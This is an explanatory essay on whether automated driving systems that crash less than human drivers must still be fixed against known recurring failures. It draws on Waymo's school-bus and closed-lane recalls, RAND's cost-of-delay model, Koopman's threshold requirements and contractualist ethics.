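# Whether driving systems must be designed against known rare failures when they are safer than human drivers overall

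## What the question is, and the terms it uses

A driving system is a combination of hardware and software that steers a vehicle and controls its speed on public roads, with or without a person supervising. Such a system can crash less often per mile than human drivers and still fail repeatedly in one recognisable situation, such as when a fire engine is parked across a lane or a school bus has its stop arm out. Regulators, engineers and ethicists disagree about whether its maker must then remove the failure or may leave it for later because the system already makes the roads safer. On the strictest view, the system should not drive at all until the failure is removed.

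In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its driving software because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep going. California had barred the cars from its freeways after several of them drove into active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and maintained that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and sharply reduce injury crashes. The recall and the safety claim are compatible, because a car can drive better than most people overall and still handle construction zones worse than they do.

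### Who is watching the road

Much depends on whether a person has to catch the system's mistakes. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, sets out the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both while a driver supervises. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task within stated limits, but a person has to be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also works within limits but needs no such person, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system can do the same wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

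Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, are *driver assistance systems*. Systems at Levels 3 to 5, such as the one in Waymo's driverless cars, are *automated driving systems*.

SAE International says that a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, so a driver has to supervise it. When Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, one could therefore answer that braking was the driver's job. Nobody can give that answer for a car with no driver. Even at Level 2 it is weaker than it seems, because the levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, and a driver who has stopped paying attention still counts as the driver. SAE calls its standard descriptive, and the standard leaves open whether a maker may rely on people to perform that role.

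### Five terms

Every automated driving system below Level 5 has an *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to work, including roads, speeds, weather and times of day. One system's domain might be freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, while another's might be a single military base in daylight at up to 25 mph. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 monitor and enforce these limits, but Level 2 systems don't have to.

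A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state to which a person or an automated system brings the car when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may pull onto the shoulder or simply stop in its lane. The stopped car can still endanger other people. Safety engineer Philip Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* lists robotaxis that stop in a driving lane and block emergency vehicles among the dangers that a car can create while reducing its own risk.

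A driving system has a *positive risk balance* if it causes no more harm overall than comparable human driving would. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a German ethics commission, makes a slightly stricter version a condition of licensing, requiring at least some reduction in harm.

Vehicle safety norms and US recall law require the *absence of unreasonable risk*, meaning that no identified risk may remain if leaving it would be unreasonable. A single defect can make a car fail this standard, however well the car performs on average. But usage varies. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found that UN and EU approval rules call a risk unreasonable when the overall level of risk is higher than with a competent and careful human driver. That is close to a positive risk balance, but with a more demanding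 human benchmark. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which sets out a formal vocabulary of risk for automated driving, also treats positive risk balance as one possible test of unreasonable risk. Two people can therefore agree that a system must be free of unreasonable risk and still disagree about the fire engine case.

A *recall* is the formal process by which a maker declares a safety defect and fixes it. For driving systems the fix is often a software update that doesn't require a visit to a garage. In the United States the maker files a report on the defect, the danger and the fix with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024), the agency appeared to be using recalls to get driving systems changed after companies had put them on the road,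 instead of approving them beforehand.

### What makes a failure known

A failure is *known*, in the sense used here, when it recurs, its occurrences share a situation or a cause, and people understand the pattern well enough to predict what the next one will be like, though not when or where it will happen. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed by Waymo, states that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross.

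A failure can count as known if it recurs in a shared situation, even if nobody has found the cause. Waymo could describe the closed-lane problem while it was still looking for a remedy. It traced its failure with stopped school buses to a software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A known failure also doesn't have to be worse than what human drivers do in the same situation. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said it believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers. Even if that is correct, a predictable way of passing a stopped school bus would still be a known failure.

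Some crashes would remain even if every known failure were fixed, and these have no common pattern, or none that anyone has found. In a thought experiment by Koopman, a city's whole fleet drives like an average 18-year-old, missing subtle cues and relying too much on quick reactions. The streets might become more dangerous than they are now, yet engineers might have no particular fault to repair. Recall law would be of little help, because regulators tend not to recall a car for a high crash rate that nobody can explain. A system's overall safety record therefore doesn't establish whether it has a known failure.

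Koopman's term "risk hot spots" is somewhat broader than "known failure". It covers any pattern of incidents with an identified common characteristic, which may be that the victims belong to one group, such as children, pedestrians or construction workers. Harm concentrated on one group can amount to *risk transfer*, a change that lowers total harm but raises the risk to identifiable people.

An unexplained failure becomes a known one when investigators find a pattern, so the number of known failures in a system depends partly on how hard its maker looks. Under any rule that attaches duties to knowledge, a maker could therefore reduce its duties by looking less.

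### Overall risk as a sum over situations

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Nolte and colleagues break the probability down further. It depends on how often a source of danger shows itself, on how long the system operates where harm is possible, and on the chance that someone or something brings a dangerous event under control. Summed over everything a vehicle meets, this gives

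R = Σ fᵢ × hᵢ

where *i* runs over the situations (an open freeway, a left turn across traffic, an emergency scene), fᵢ is how often the vehicle meets situation *i* per million miles, and hᵢ is the average harm per encounter. The situations have to cover all driving without overlapping. The harm in hᵢ is expected harm, so a run of lucky escapes does not bring it to zero. Waymo's closed lanes had added nothing to its count of injury crashes, but that alone does not make driving into a construction zone harmless.

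Here is an example with invented numbers, in injury crashes per million miles.

| Situation | Human drivers | Driving system | System compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency scenes | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 times as many |
| Everywhere else | 1.99 | 0.35 | about 82% fewer |
| All driving | 2.00 | 0.40 | 80% fewer |

The system crashes 80% less often than human drivers overall but five times as often at emergency scenes. These scenes account for 0.5% of human drivers' crashes and 12.5% of the system's. Eliminating the system's crashes there would therefore cut its total by 12.5%, from 0.40 to 0.35, while reducing them to the human level would cut it by 10%.

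Suppose also that a vehicle meets 100 emergency scenes per million miles. Human drivers then have an injury crash at one scene in 10,000, and the system at one in 2,000. Both are rare enough that a passenger could ride for a lifetime without seeing one. Over 100 million miles, a fleet using the system would have five of these crashes and 40 injury crashes in total, compared with one and 200 for human drivers. The four extra crashes could hurt firefighters, police officers, tow-truck drivers and anyone else at the scene, including the people in the car. Most of the 160 crashes avoided would have hurt other people.

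Engineers can reduce the formula's emergency-scene term by lowering the harm per encounter, which is a fix in the ordinary sense. The operator can also reduce it by keeping the cars away from such scenes, which lowers the number of encounters.

### What "must" can mean

A requirement to design a system against a known failure can mean at least four things. The most demanding is that the maker must prevent the failure before release. European law leans this way. Nolte and colleagues describe type approval, the licensing of vehicles before sale, as a way to make companies prove that their systems are safe. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also wanted makers to design their vehicles so that critical situations do not arise. But developers cannot anticipate every scenario in open traffic, as Nolte and colleagues acknowledge, so this duty can fairly cover only failures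 that somebody knew about or could have found by looking.

A second meaning is that the maker must fix the failure once it is known. The system may have been on the road for years and may stay there while engineers work on a fix. Recalls usually work this way.

Or the maker may have to stop or restrict the system until it has a fix. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while the final remedy for flooded lanes was still in development, and that every affected car had these interim changes by April 20, 2026. Halting all freeway driving was a much broader restriction. Restricting and fixing are separate duties, and regulators ask about them separately. When the Austin school district complained about school buses, NHTSA official Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off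 times and whether it had an appropriate software fix.

The two duties can have very different consequences. In the invented example, suppose the fleet would drive 100 million miles before the fix is ready. Leaving the system in service during that time would result in five injury crashes at emergency scenes. Withdrawing it altogether would result in 160 more crashes in total if human drivers took over all those miles. A narrower restriction that kept the cars away from emergency scenes might prevent most of the five with little added harm, if the operator could locate the scenes in time.

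Finally, "must" can mean that the maker has to fix the failure if the cost is reasonable. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) recommends risk assessment where cost has to be balanced against safety, and notes that such schemes often include a level at which a hazard is acceptable if its risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". Similarly, the Ethics Commission's rule for systems already on the road requires makers to keep improving them where this is technologically possible and reasonable. This condition is about how much a maker has to do, while the other three meanings are about when it has to act, so the condition can be added to any of them. It probably should be, in some form, since even Koopman, who wants firm thresholds, grants that economics limits how much safety anyone can get.

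### Three positions

Some people judge a driving system by its overall crash record. They hold that it may drive if it does less harm than comparable human driving, and that a known failure matters only for the harm it adds to the total. Others, including Koopman, hold that a known failure must be eliminated whatever the total, because acceptable safety consists of several separate requirements, and exceeding one cannot make up for falling short on another. A third position is that the maker must fix a known failure when the fix is reasonable, given its cost and the harm it would prevent.

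Someone in the first camp would let the invented system drive and treat the 12.5% as one possible improvement among many. Koopman would call the system unacceptable as it stands because of the fivefold risk at emergency scenes. Someone who holds the third view would need to know what the fix costs before answering.

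## The case for judging a driving system by its overall crash record

People who judge driving systems by the overall crash record hold that a prevented death counts the same wherever it would have happened. If a system kills one firefighter at an emergency scene and saves ten people at ordinary junctions, nine more people are alive than if humans had done the driving. Keeping such a system off the road therefore leads to deaths too, because people keep travelling with human drivers in the meantime. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American policy research institute RAND, argued early on that waiting for cars that operate perfectly keeps "far-from-perfect human drivers behind the wheel".

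Ten years later, defenders of this view can point to a working fleet. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Waymos save lives. So why are some people still skeptical?* (2026) opens with a woman, never to be identified, who will get home this year because a Waymo was on the road. The column contrasts her with the 36,640 people who died in American traffic in 2025. Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026) accuses politicians who slow the cars' arrival of having "blood on their hands". Even a critical article, The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, describes the enthusiasts' case as "straightforward moral arithmetic".

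### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked how many lives the country might lose while it waited for perfect cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to answer him in their 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. The report compares allowing the sale of automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

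The comparison runs on a simple model, which Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe separately. The user supplies the assumptions: how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars get safer, when automated cars arrive and how fast they spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later on, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then estimates each year's road deaths with and without automated cars. If the amount of travel stays the same, the lives saved in a year come to roughly

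L = D × a × b

where D is the number of deaths if humans did all the driving, a is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and b is how much safer they are per mile. Suppose D is 40,000. Cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of the miles save 400 people a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two possible futures.

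| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves ran 500 such futures with different assumptions. Waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term, and early release led to fewer deaths in the short term in nearly all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release could save thousands of lives over 15 years and perhaps hundreds of thousands over 30. Waiting could lead to about the same number of deaths if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, but the RAND report calls those conditions implausible.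 RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.

The two futures in the table differ by 520,000 lives over a 20-year delay, or about 2,200 for each month of delay. Figures of this size make the argument against delay forceful, but few of the saved lives depend on the mediocre early cars. If adoption and safety both rise in a straight line and D stays level, less than a tenth of the 1.1 million lives are saved before 2035. Almost all the rest are saved by cars that are already 90% safer. Early release saves more lives mainly because people start switching 20 years sooner, and partly because the cars become nearly perfect five years sooner. The user of the model enters both of these as assumptions, and Kalra and Groves are clear that the model predicts neither.

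The assumption about learning is that machine-learning systems improve with experience, so a large fleet on many roads improves faster than a small one. Waymo's history fits this rather badly. By March 2026 its cars had driven more than 220 million miles and, according to the Los Angeles Times column, had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, though this figure is based on small counts. Yet The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the company's school bus recall of December 2025 covered only a little over 3,000 vehicles. If the 94% figure is roughly right, Waymo reached what RAND called nearly perfect with a fleet that is tiny by national standards, which is close to the condition that RAND's report described as implausible.

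A defender can answer that Waymo still learned on public roads, and that a company confined to a test track would never have got as far. This is probably true, but it supports a slow, controlled release much better than it supports selling cars to everyone once they are 10% better than human drivers. In testimony from RAND (2018), Kalra herself proposed rules that would increase the cars' exposure gradually as they met stricter safety criteria.

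### The medical trial analogy

In late 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin wrote in *The New York Times* that the rapid expansion of self-driving cars was a public health imperative. He compared Waymo's results to those of a medical trial that researchers end early because the treatment is working so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. In an NHPR interview, *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he described a reduction of more than 90% in the most serious types of crash.

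In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier presented this argument alongside the opposite one from a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. One of the book's authors finds it odd that testing continues. If a drug trial had caused so many deaths, he argues, somebody would have halted it and investigated, and the drug company could not have defended itself by saying that cancer patients would have died anyway. Schneier found both arguments compelling and did not choose between them.

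He was probably too generous to the book. As several of his readers objected, a trial compares deaths among treated and untreated patients, and researchers stop it for harm when the treated patients do worse. Likewise, the number of deaths in robotaxi crashes means little until it is compared with the number human drivers would have caused over the same miles.

Slotkin's version also has gaps. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) accepts that Waymo's data meet the minimum requirements for an early signal, which are a count of miles and a defined set of outcomes. But human drivers kill someone only about once every 100 million miles, and the data covered 96 million. A trial of that size might provide enough evidence about injuries to justify stopping early, but it can show very little about deaths. Waymo also keeps changing its software, whereas a drug stays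 the same after approval. One of those changes introduced the school bus failure, so no number of miles on earlier versions could have revealed it.

The drug analogy supports Slotkin's argument least when it comes to known failures. A drug can be far better than a placebo overall and still be dangerous for patients with a particular heart condition, so doctors prescribe it widely but withhold it from those patients. By the same reasoning, a city would let the cars drive but keep them away from situations they handle badly. Unlike a patient who can refuse a drug, a firefighter working at the roadside also has no say in which cars come past.

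### Ranking the fixes

Someone who holds this position does not ignore the parked fire engine. It goes on a list with every other source of crashes, and the maker works through the list in order of lives saved per unit of effort. The principle comes from the economics of public health. Tengs (1995), which collects cost-effectiveness figures for more than 500 life-saving measures in the United States, states that efficiency requires the last dollar spent on each to do the same amount of good. Applied to driving, the priority of a fix for situation *i* is

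priorityᵢ = fᵢ × Δhᵢ / cᵢ

where fᵢ is again how often the vehicle meets the situation, Δhᵢ is how much the fix would reduce the harm per encounter, and cᵢ is what the fix costs.

Suppose an engineer would need ten months to eliminate the invented system's five emergency-scene crashes per 100 million miles, but two months to prevent four left-turn crashes over the same distance. Work on left turns would prevent two crashes for each month of work, and work on emergency scenes would prevent half a crash, so left turns come first. If someone finds a way to fix the emergency scenes in one month, that fix would prevent five crashes for a month of work and would come first instead.

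This rule may often favor fixing known failures, since a fault with an identified cause is usually easier to fix than driving that is mediocre overall. Slotkin makes roughly this argument about school buses. He called the failure serious and said that the cars could not be allowed to keep passing stopped buses. He also pointed out that impatient human drivers do it hundreds of thousands of times a year, and that Waymo, unlike them, could correct the mistake quickly with a software update.

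Waymo's school bus problem has taken longer to fix than expected. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into the remedy because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said that every affected car had it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Whatever the query finds, a maker that ranks its fixes has to estimate in advance how much each will achieve, and those estimates can be badly wrong.

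Under this approach, the cars keep driving while engineers fix known failures, as Waymo's did when it announced the school bus recall. The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had a twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers, Axios reported. Waymo refused to suspend service around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, although the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

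Peña said that high standards meant recognising when the cars' behaviour should be better. He used the record to justify keeping the cars on the road, not to argue for leaving the failure alone. The statistic he picked was rather loose for that purpose. A count of all pedestrian injuries is weak evidence of what happens when a child crosses in front of a stopped bus, because so few of a car's miles involve that situation.

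### Vivid failures and common ones

Defenders of the overall record think the debate is distorted because a car that drives around a fire engine is more likely to end up in a video than one that brakes slightly late in ordinary traffic, even if late braking hurts more people. When Reason's interviewer raised the fleet's record with a New York state senator, the senator answered that a Waymo had struck a child in California. Reason dismissed this as an isolated incident and added that the child was unhurt. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames the common illusion of being an above-average driver for slowing adoption. In the earlier interview he also blamed people's fear of dangers they feel they cannot control.

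Engineers who follow public attention may work on the wrong problem. In the invented example, a team that spends a year eliminating the five crashes at emergency scenes does less good than one that cuts the other 35 by a fifth, which would prevent seven. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a similar case, where crashes at emergency scenes cause a public outcry and the maker has to issue an update before anyone knows whether its cars do worse there than human drivers. Koopman and Widen use the case to show that the public will not accept some patterns of harm. A defender of the overall record would say that the maker had to set its priorities in response to the outcry, without evidence.

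This argument holds only if engineering effort is scarce. That may be true at a small company, but Alphabet can afford separate teams to work on fire engines and left turns.

Vivid cases can also provide information that the injury count leaves out. Austin's schools documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and in one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. An event like that gets no weight in a ranking by recorded injuries. But the formula uses expected harm, which engineers can hardly estimate for a rare event without studying its near misses.

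Public fear also affects the total harm from crashes. Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against a single crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and so cause the greatest loss of life. She concluded that the right moment for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly answers the claim that overall benefits outweigh everything else by arguing that cars meant to improve safety must behave acceptably, or people will not trust them. A maker who cares only about total harm may therefore have good reason to start with the failures that frighten people. Slotkin would rather correct the fear, and Schneier expects people to judge deaths caused by computer drivers more like those caused by human drivers as they get used to the technology. Until public attitudes change, makers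 still have to take these fears into account.

### Does fixing a failure really mean delay?

RAND compares releasing cars now with waiting up to 20 years for cars that are better at everything. Fixing the fire engine failure is a much smaller demand. The figure of 2,200 lives a month applies only if the whole country switches to automated cars later, and one company's late launch in one city would not cause that. In many cases no delay is needed, because the maker can write the fix while the cars are on the road.

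Defenders of judging a system by its overall crash record reply that conditions for release accumulate. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, reports with approval that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has demanded of Waymo "Prove it before you deploy it". If every known failure blocks release, and every million miles of testing reveals another, the system may never be released. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers every known failure, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers only severe failures with a foreseeable fix.

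The argument from learning also does not justify delaying a fix. Driving more miles reveals unknown failures, which is a reason to accept that newly released cars will have some. Once engineers understand a failure, they learn very little from another crash of the same kind. They may need more miles to test a fix, but only after they have written it.

Some people would go further than Kalra and Groves and accept more deaths now in return for far fewer later. Koopman and Widen call this the long-view utilitarian argument, and think the industry relies on it without quite saying so. Acting on it would expose people to extra risk today for a future benefit that may never arrive. The 10% rule avoids the worst of this because it requires the cars to be safer than human drivers from the start. But someone must establish that they are, and Koopman and Widen doubt that anyone can do so for deaths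 in the early years.

The cost-of-delay argument also assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. Hatlestad, a climate campaigner, writes that nearly half of the 121 million miles that Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger in the car. If that were true of the invented fleet, it would drive about two miles for every mile with a passenger, and its 0.40 injury crashes per million miles would become about 0.80 per million miles with a passenger. That would be about 60% below the human rate of 2.00, instead of 80%. The comparison is a little unfair because human taxi drivers also drive without passengers, but some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken a bus.

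Hatlestad adds that human driving can get safer too. Helsinki went a full year without a traffic death, largely by slowing traffic. Defenders of robotaxis can welcome this, since a city can have both robotaxis and safer human drivers, but delaying robotaxis does less harm as human driving gets safer.

The most damaging objection is that a maker judged only by its overall crash record can leave a known failure in place even when the fix is inexpensive. Suppose an engineer could eliminate the invented system's crashes at emergency scenes in a week, but the maker doesn't bother. The maker can still truthfully advertise that its cars crash 80% less often than human drivers. Koopman and Widen predict that at least some of the public will object to systematic losses that a maker could have prevented at reasonable cost, regardless of the total losses.

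Defenders can fairly reply that this maker fails by their own ranking, which would put a fix that takes a week and prevents five crashes at the very top. But a comparison with human drivers doesn't enforce that ranking, and the safer the system already is, the more fixes its maker can skip and still pass. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare the system with the one its maker could reasonably have built, which would require knowing what each fix costs.

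## The case for removing known failures whatever the overall record

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want to judge driving systems by several minimum requirements instead of a single comparison with human drivers. A system would have to meet all of them.

### Thresholds instead of a score

Koopman takes the idea from Herbert Simon, who proposed almost 80 years ago that decision-makers should often "satisfice" instead of looking for the best possible option. They set a threshold for each thing that matters and accept the first option that passes every one. Koopman gives the example of people in a closed space who need both air and water to survive for a few days, so extra air can't make up for running out of water.

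Someone who judges by the overall crash record accepts a system when its total risk R is no higher than that of human drivers. Someone who satisfices accepts it only when

gⱼ ≤ tⱼ for every requirement j

where gⱼ measures how badly the system does on requirement j and tⱼ is the worst result allowed. The invented system from earlier passes the first test easily but fails the second if one requirement is that it do no worse than human drivers at emergency scenes.

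Koopman thinks it is a mistake to keep a single score and count crashes at emergency scenes more heavily, because any such weighting lets safety gains for one group offset harm to another. He asks whether a pedestrian's death should count twice as much as a passenger's, or three times, and whether a maker that prevents one passenger's death may then let its cars run some red lights. In the invented example, each crash at an emergency scene would have to count as more than 41 ordinary crashes before the system scored worse than human drivers. But rejecting the system because it fails a threshold for emergency scenes alone lets one extra crash there outweigh 41 avoided elsewhere.

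Koopman's 2026 list has eight requirements, which he offers as examples.

| Requirement | What the system must achieve |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more statistical harm than comparable human-driven vehicles |
| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver |
| No risk transfer | No substantive rise in risk for an identifiable group of road users |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
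| Road rules | Obeys them, except where a reasonable human driver would not |
| Non-negligence | No behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Standards | Conforms to the industry's safety and security standards |
| Transport system | Does not make travel as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing people away from buses |

Koopman and Widen's 2024 version of the list had six items, including ethics and equity. Koopman's slides for a 2024 talk, *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, added public trust. Koopman bases the items on what various groups want from the cars rather than on a single principle, and he thinks those groups should have a say in setting the thresholds.

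Taken literally, the fourth requirement ruled out Waymo's system while the company was still looking for a way to handle closed freeway lanes. The school bus failure breaches the requirement on road rules no matter how the cars compare with human drivers. The framework is otherwise more lenient than it sounds. Several thresholds only require the system to match a competent human driver. A trivial known failure, such as occasionally braking too hard for a plastic bag, might breach none of them. Once a system meets every requirement, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

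### When one group bears the remaining harm

Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes automated overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, killed by speeding cars that had just run a red light. He expects news of the dead children to overshadow news of the 30,000 people saved, and thinks it should, because human drivers kill far fewer schoolchildren through reckless driving. Koopman and Widen had earlier imagined a smaller improvement, in which deaths fall by half but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

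The example is less clear than it looks because readers could be reacting to any of four things: the victims are children, the cars are breaking the law, more children die than before, and all the deaths have the same cause. The shared cause probably matters a great deal, since making the cars stop at red lights near schools would prevent almost all the deaths, and it is outrageous that nobody has done so. But people who judge by the overall record would be outraged too, because this fix would be their first priority. The two views conflict only if no fix is possible and the choice is between 40,000 deaths across the whole population and 10,000 deaths of children. It is then much harder to say that humans should keep driving.

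Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, gives a cleaner case, in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The vehicle breaks no law and has no obvious flaw to fix, so an objection has to rest on who dies. Goodall concludes cautiously that such a vehicle "may not be acceptable". Koopman has a similar case in which affluent robotaxi passengers face no risk while the risk to pedestrians triples. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so pedestrian deaths would rise to about 22,600, but total deaths would still fall by more than 40%. It seems wrong for the passengers to get the benefit while pedestrians bear the added risk.

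Companies may have a commercial reason to let this happen, because their customers are the passengers rather than the firefighters at the roadside. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that firms usually base their decisions on what customers want, and would probably not comply with an ethical restriction that reduced their profits.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by an independent group of 14 experts appointed by the European Commission, turns the concern about risk transfer into a recommendation. It recommends that makers ensure their vehicles do not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving. It adds, on grounds of justice, that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, should face more risk than before. Less congestion or cleaner air cannot compensate for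 more injuries. Each new model and software update has to meet the standard separately, so a maker could not use the good record of earlier releases to excuse a bad one, such as the release that introduced the school bus failure.

The experts would also let regulators use the cars to reduce existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer more than their share of harm, regulators could require cars to slow down near them and give them more room, as long as total harm to other groups does not rise above its present level.

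Even so, a system with a serious known failure could satisfy the European standard, because the standard's categories are broad. A child who crosses in front of a stopped school bus counts as a pedestrian, and pedestrians as a whole are much safer if Waymo's figures are right. A regulator would notice the problem only by treating children at school buses as a separate category. The experts do ask makers to monitor near-collisions and individual functions, such as traffic light recognition, which would help a regulator see the pattern, but they do not require each function to be as good as a human driver's.

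### Justifying a risk to each person

The objection to trading one person's safety for another's has a basis in contractualism, the theory that people should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists generally compare individuals' complaints one by one. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) describes their wish to limit "aggregative reasoning", which ranks principles at least partly by their expected benefits and burdens summed over everyone. On her account, they must reject trade-offs in which small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

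Driving systems don't quite fit that description, because they save some people's lives. If a firefighter complains that the system will kill him at an emergency scene, a motorist has an equally strong complaint that without it a human driver will kill her at a junction.

*Ex ante* contractualism judges a policy by what each person can expect before anyone knows who will die. Frick (2015) defends it in *Contractualism and social risk*. On this view, a policy that improves everyone's prospects is easy to justify, even if it is certain to kill somebody. A firefighter faces risk from traffic at emergency scenes, but also when she drives to work and crosses streets. Suppose the invented system replaces all human drivers, so that her risk at emergency scenes rises fivefold while her risk from other traffic falls by about 82%. She is safer overall if other traffic was originally more than about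 five times as dangerous to her as traffic at emergency scenes. Many firefighters would probably gain, but a tow-truck driver who spends every shift on a freeway shoulder might lose.

Frick would call the tow-truck driver's case competitive, because some people's prospects improve while other people's get worse. Suppose that 100 tow-truck drivers each face an extra risk of death of 4 in 10,000 per year, while 100,000 motorists each face a risk that is lower by 1 in 10,000. The expected result each year is 0.04 more deaths among the drivers and ten fewer among the motorists. A contractualist who compares individuals weighs one driver's increase of 4 in 10,000 against one motorist's reduction of 1 in 10,000, so the driver has the stronger complaint however many motorists there are. Koopman's ban on risk transfer leads to a similar conclusion.

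Consequentialists, who judge a policy by its total results, reply that ten people would then die each year to spare a small group a fairly small risk. Each of the ten has as much to lose as any tow-truck driver. The only difference is that they do not yet know they are the ones in danger. Many ordinary activities would also fail the test. Delivery vans, for example, endanger pedestrians who never order anything.

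Some contractualists meet this difficulty by allowing the activity while requiring society to compensate the people it endangers or make reasonable efforts to reduce the harm. The makers of driving systems could reduce the harm by fixing the failure. Consequentialists can accept this too. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) states the principle that, other things being equal, we should reduce the risk of death and injury on the roads if we can keep all or most of the benefits of car travel. The paper uses this principle to question whether people should go on driving themselves once automated vehicles are safer and cost about the same. But it applies equally to automated vehicles, and it implies that engineers should fix the fire engine failure if they can do so without making the service worse. Consequentialists do reject taking the cars off the road in the meantime if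 that would cause more harm than it prevents.

### No free pass for a red light

Koopman and Widen also argue from how courts treat human drivers. They imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing while its licensed driver is asleep in a reclining seat that the maker supplied. If a person had been driving, a court would probably find negligence, and earlier good driving would be no defence. A person who saves 1,000 lives, they write, gets no "coupon for one free homicide", and someone who causes a crash by running a red light while drunk cannot cite 40 years of perfect driving. The court may consider a person's history in setting the penalty but not in deciding guilt. They want to hold a computer driver to the same standard, even if it has halved the number of deaths.

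This is a good answer to a company that cites its safety record after a crash, but it is less relevant to whether the company's other cars may keep driving. A court that finds a woman guilty of running one red light lets her drive home without proving that she will never run another. It may take away her licence if she does it repeatedly, and Koopman's requirement about behaviour that could lead to a driver losing their licence builds on this practice.

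But applying the requirement depends on who counts as the driver, since all the cars in a fleet run essentially the same software. Koopman admits in a footnote that it is unclear how licence points should add up across a fleet. If the whole fleet counts as one driver, almost any human with the 19 school bus violations that Austin's schools documented would lose their licence, but no human has driven 220 million miles. If each car counts as a separate driver, a company with thousands of cars could break the same rule thousands of times before any one car had a bad record.

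Treating each car separately seems the worse mistake. When one person drives past a stopped school bus, we learn almost nothing about the next driver, but when an automated car does it because of a software fault, every car with the same software is likely to do it in similar conditions. A known failure is in this way more like a bad habit than a moment's inattention, and courts and licensing authorities have good reason to treat bad habits more severely.

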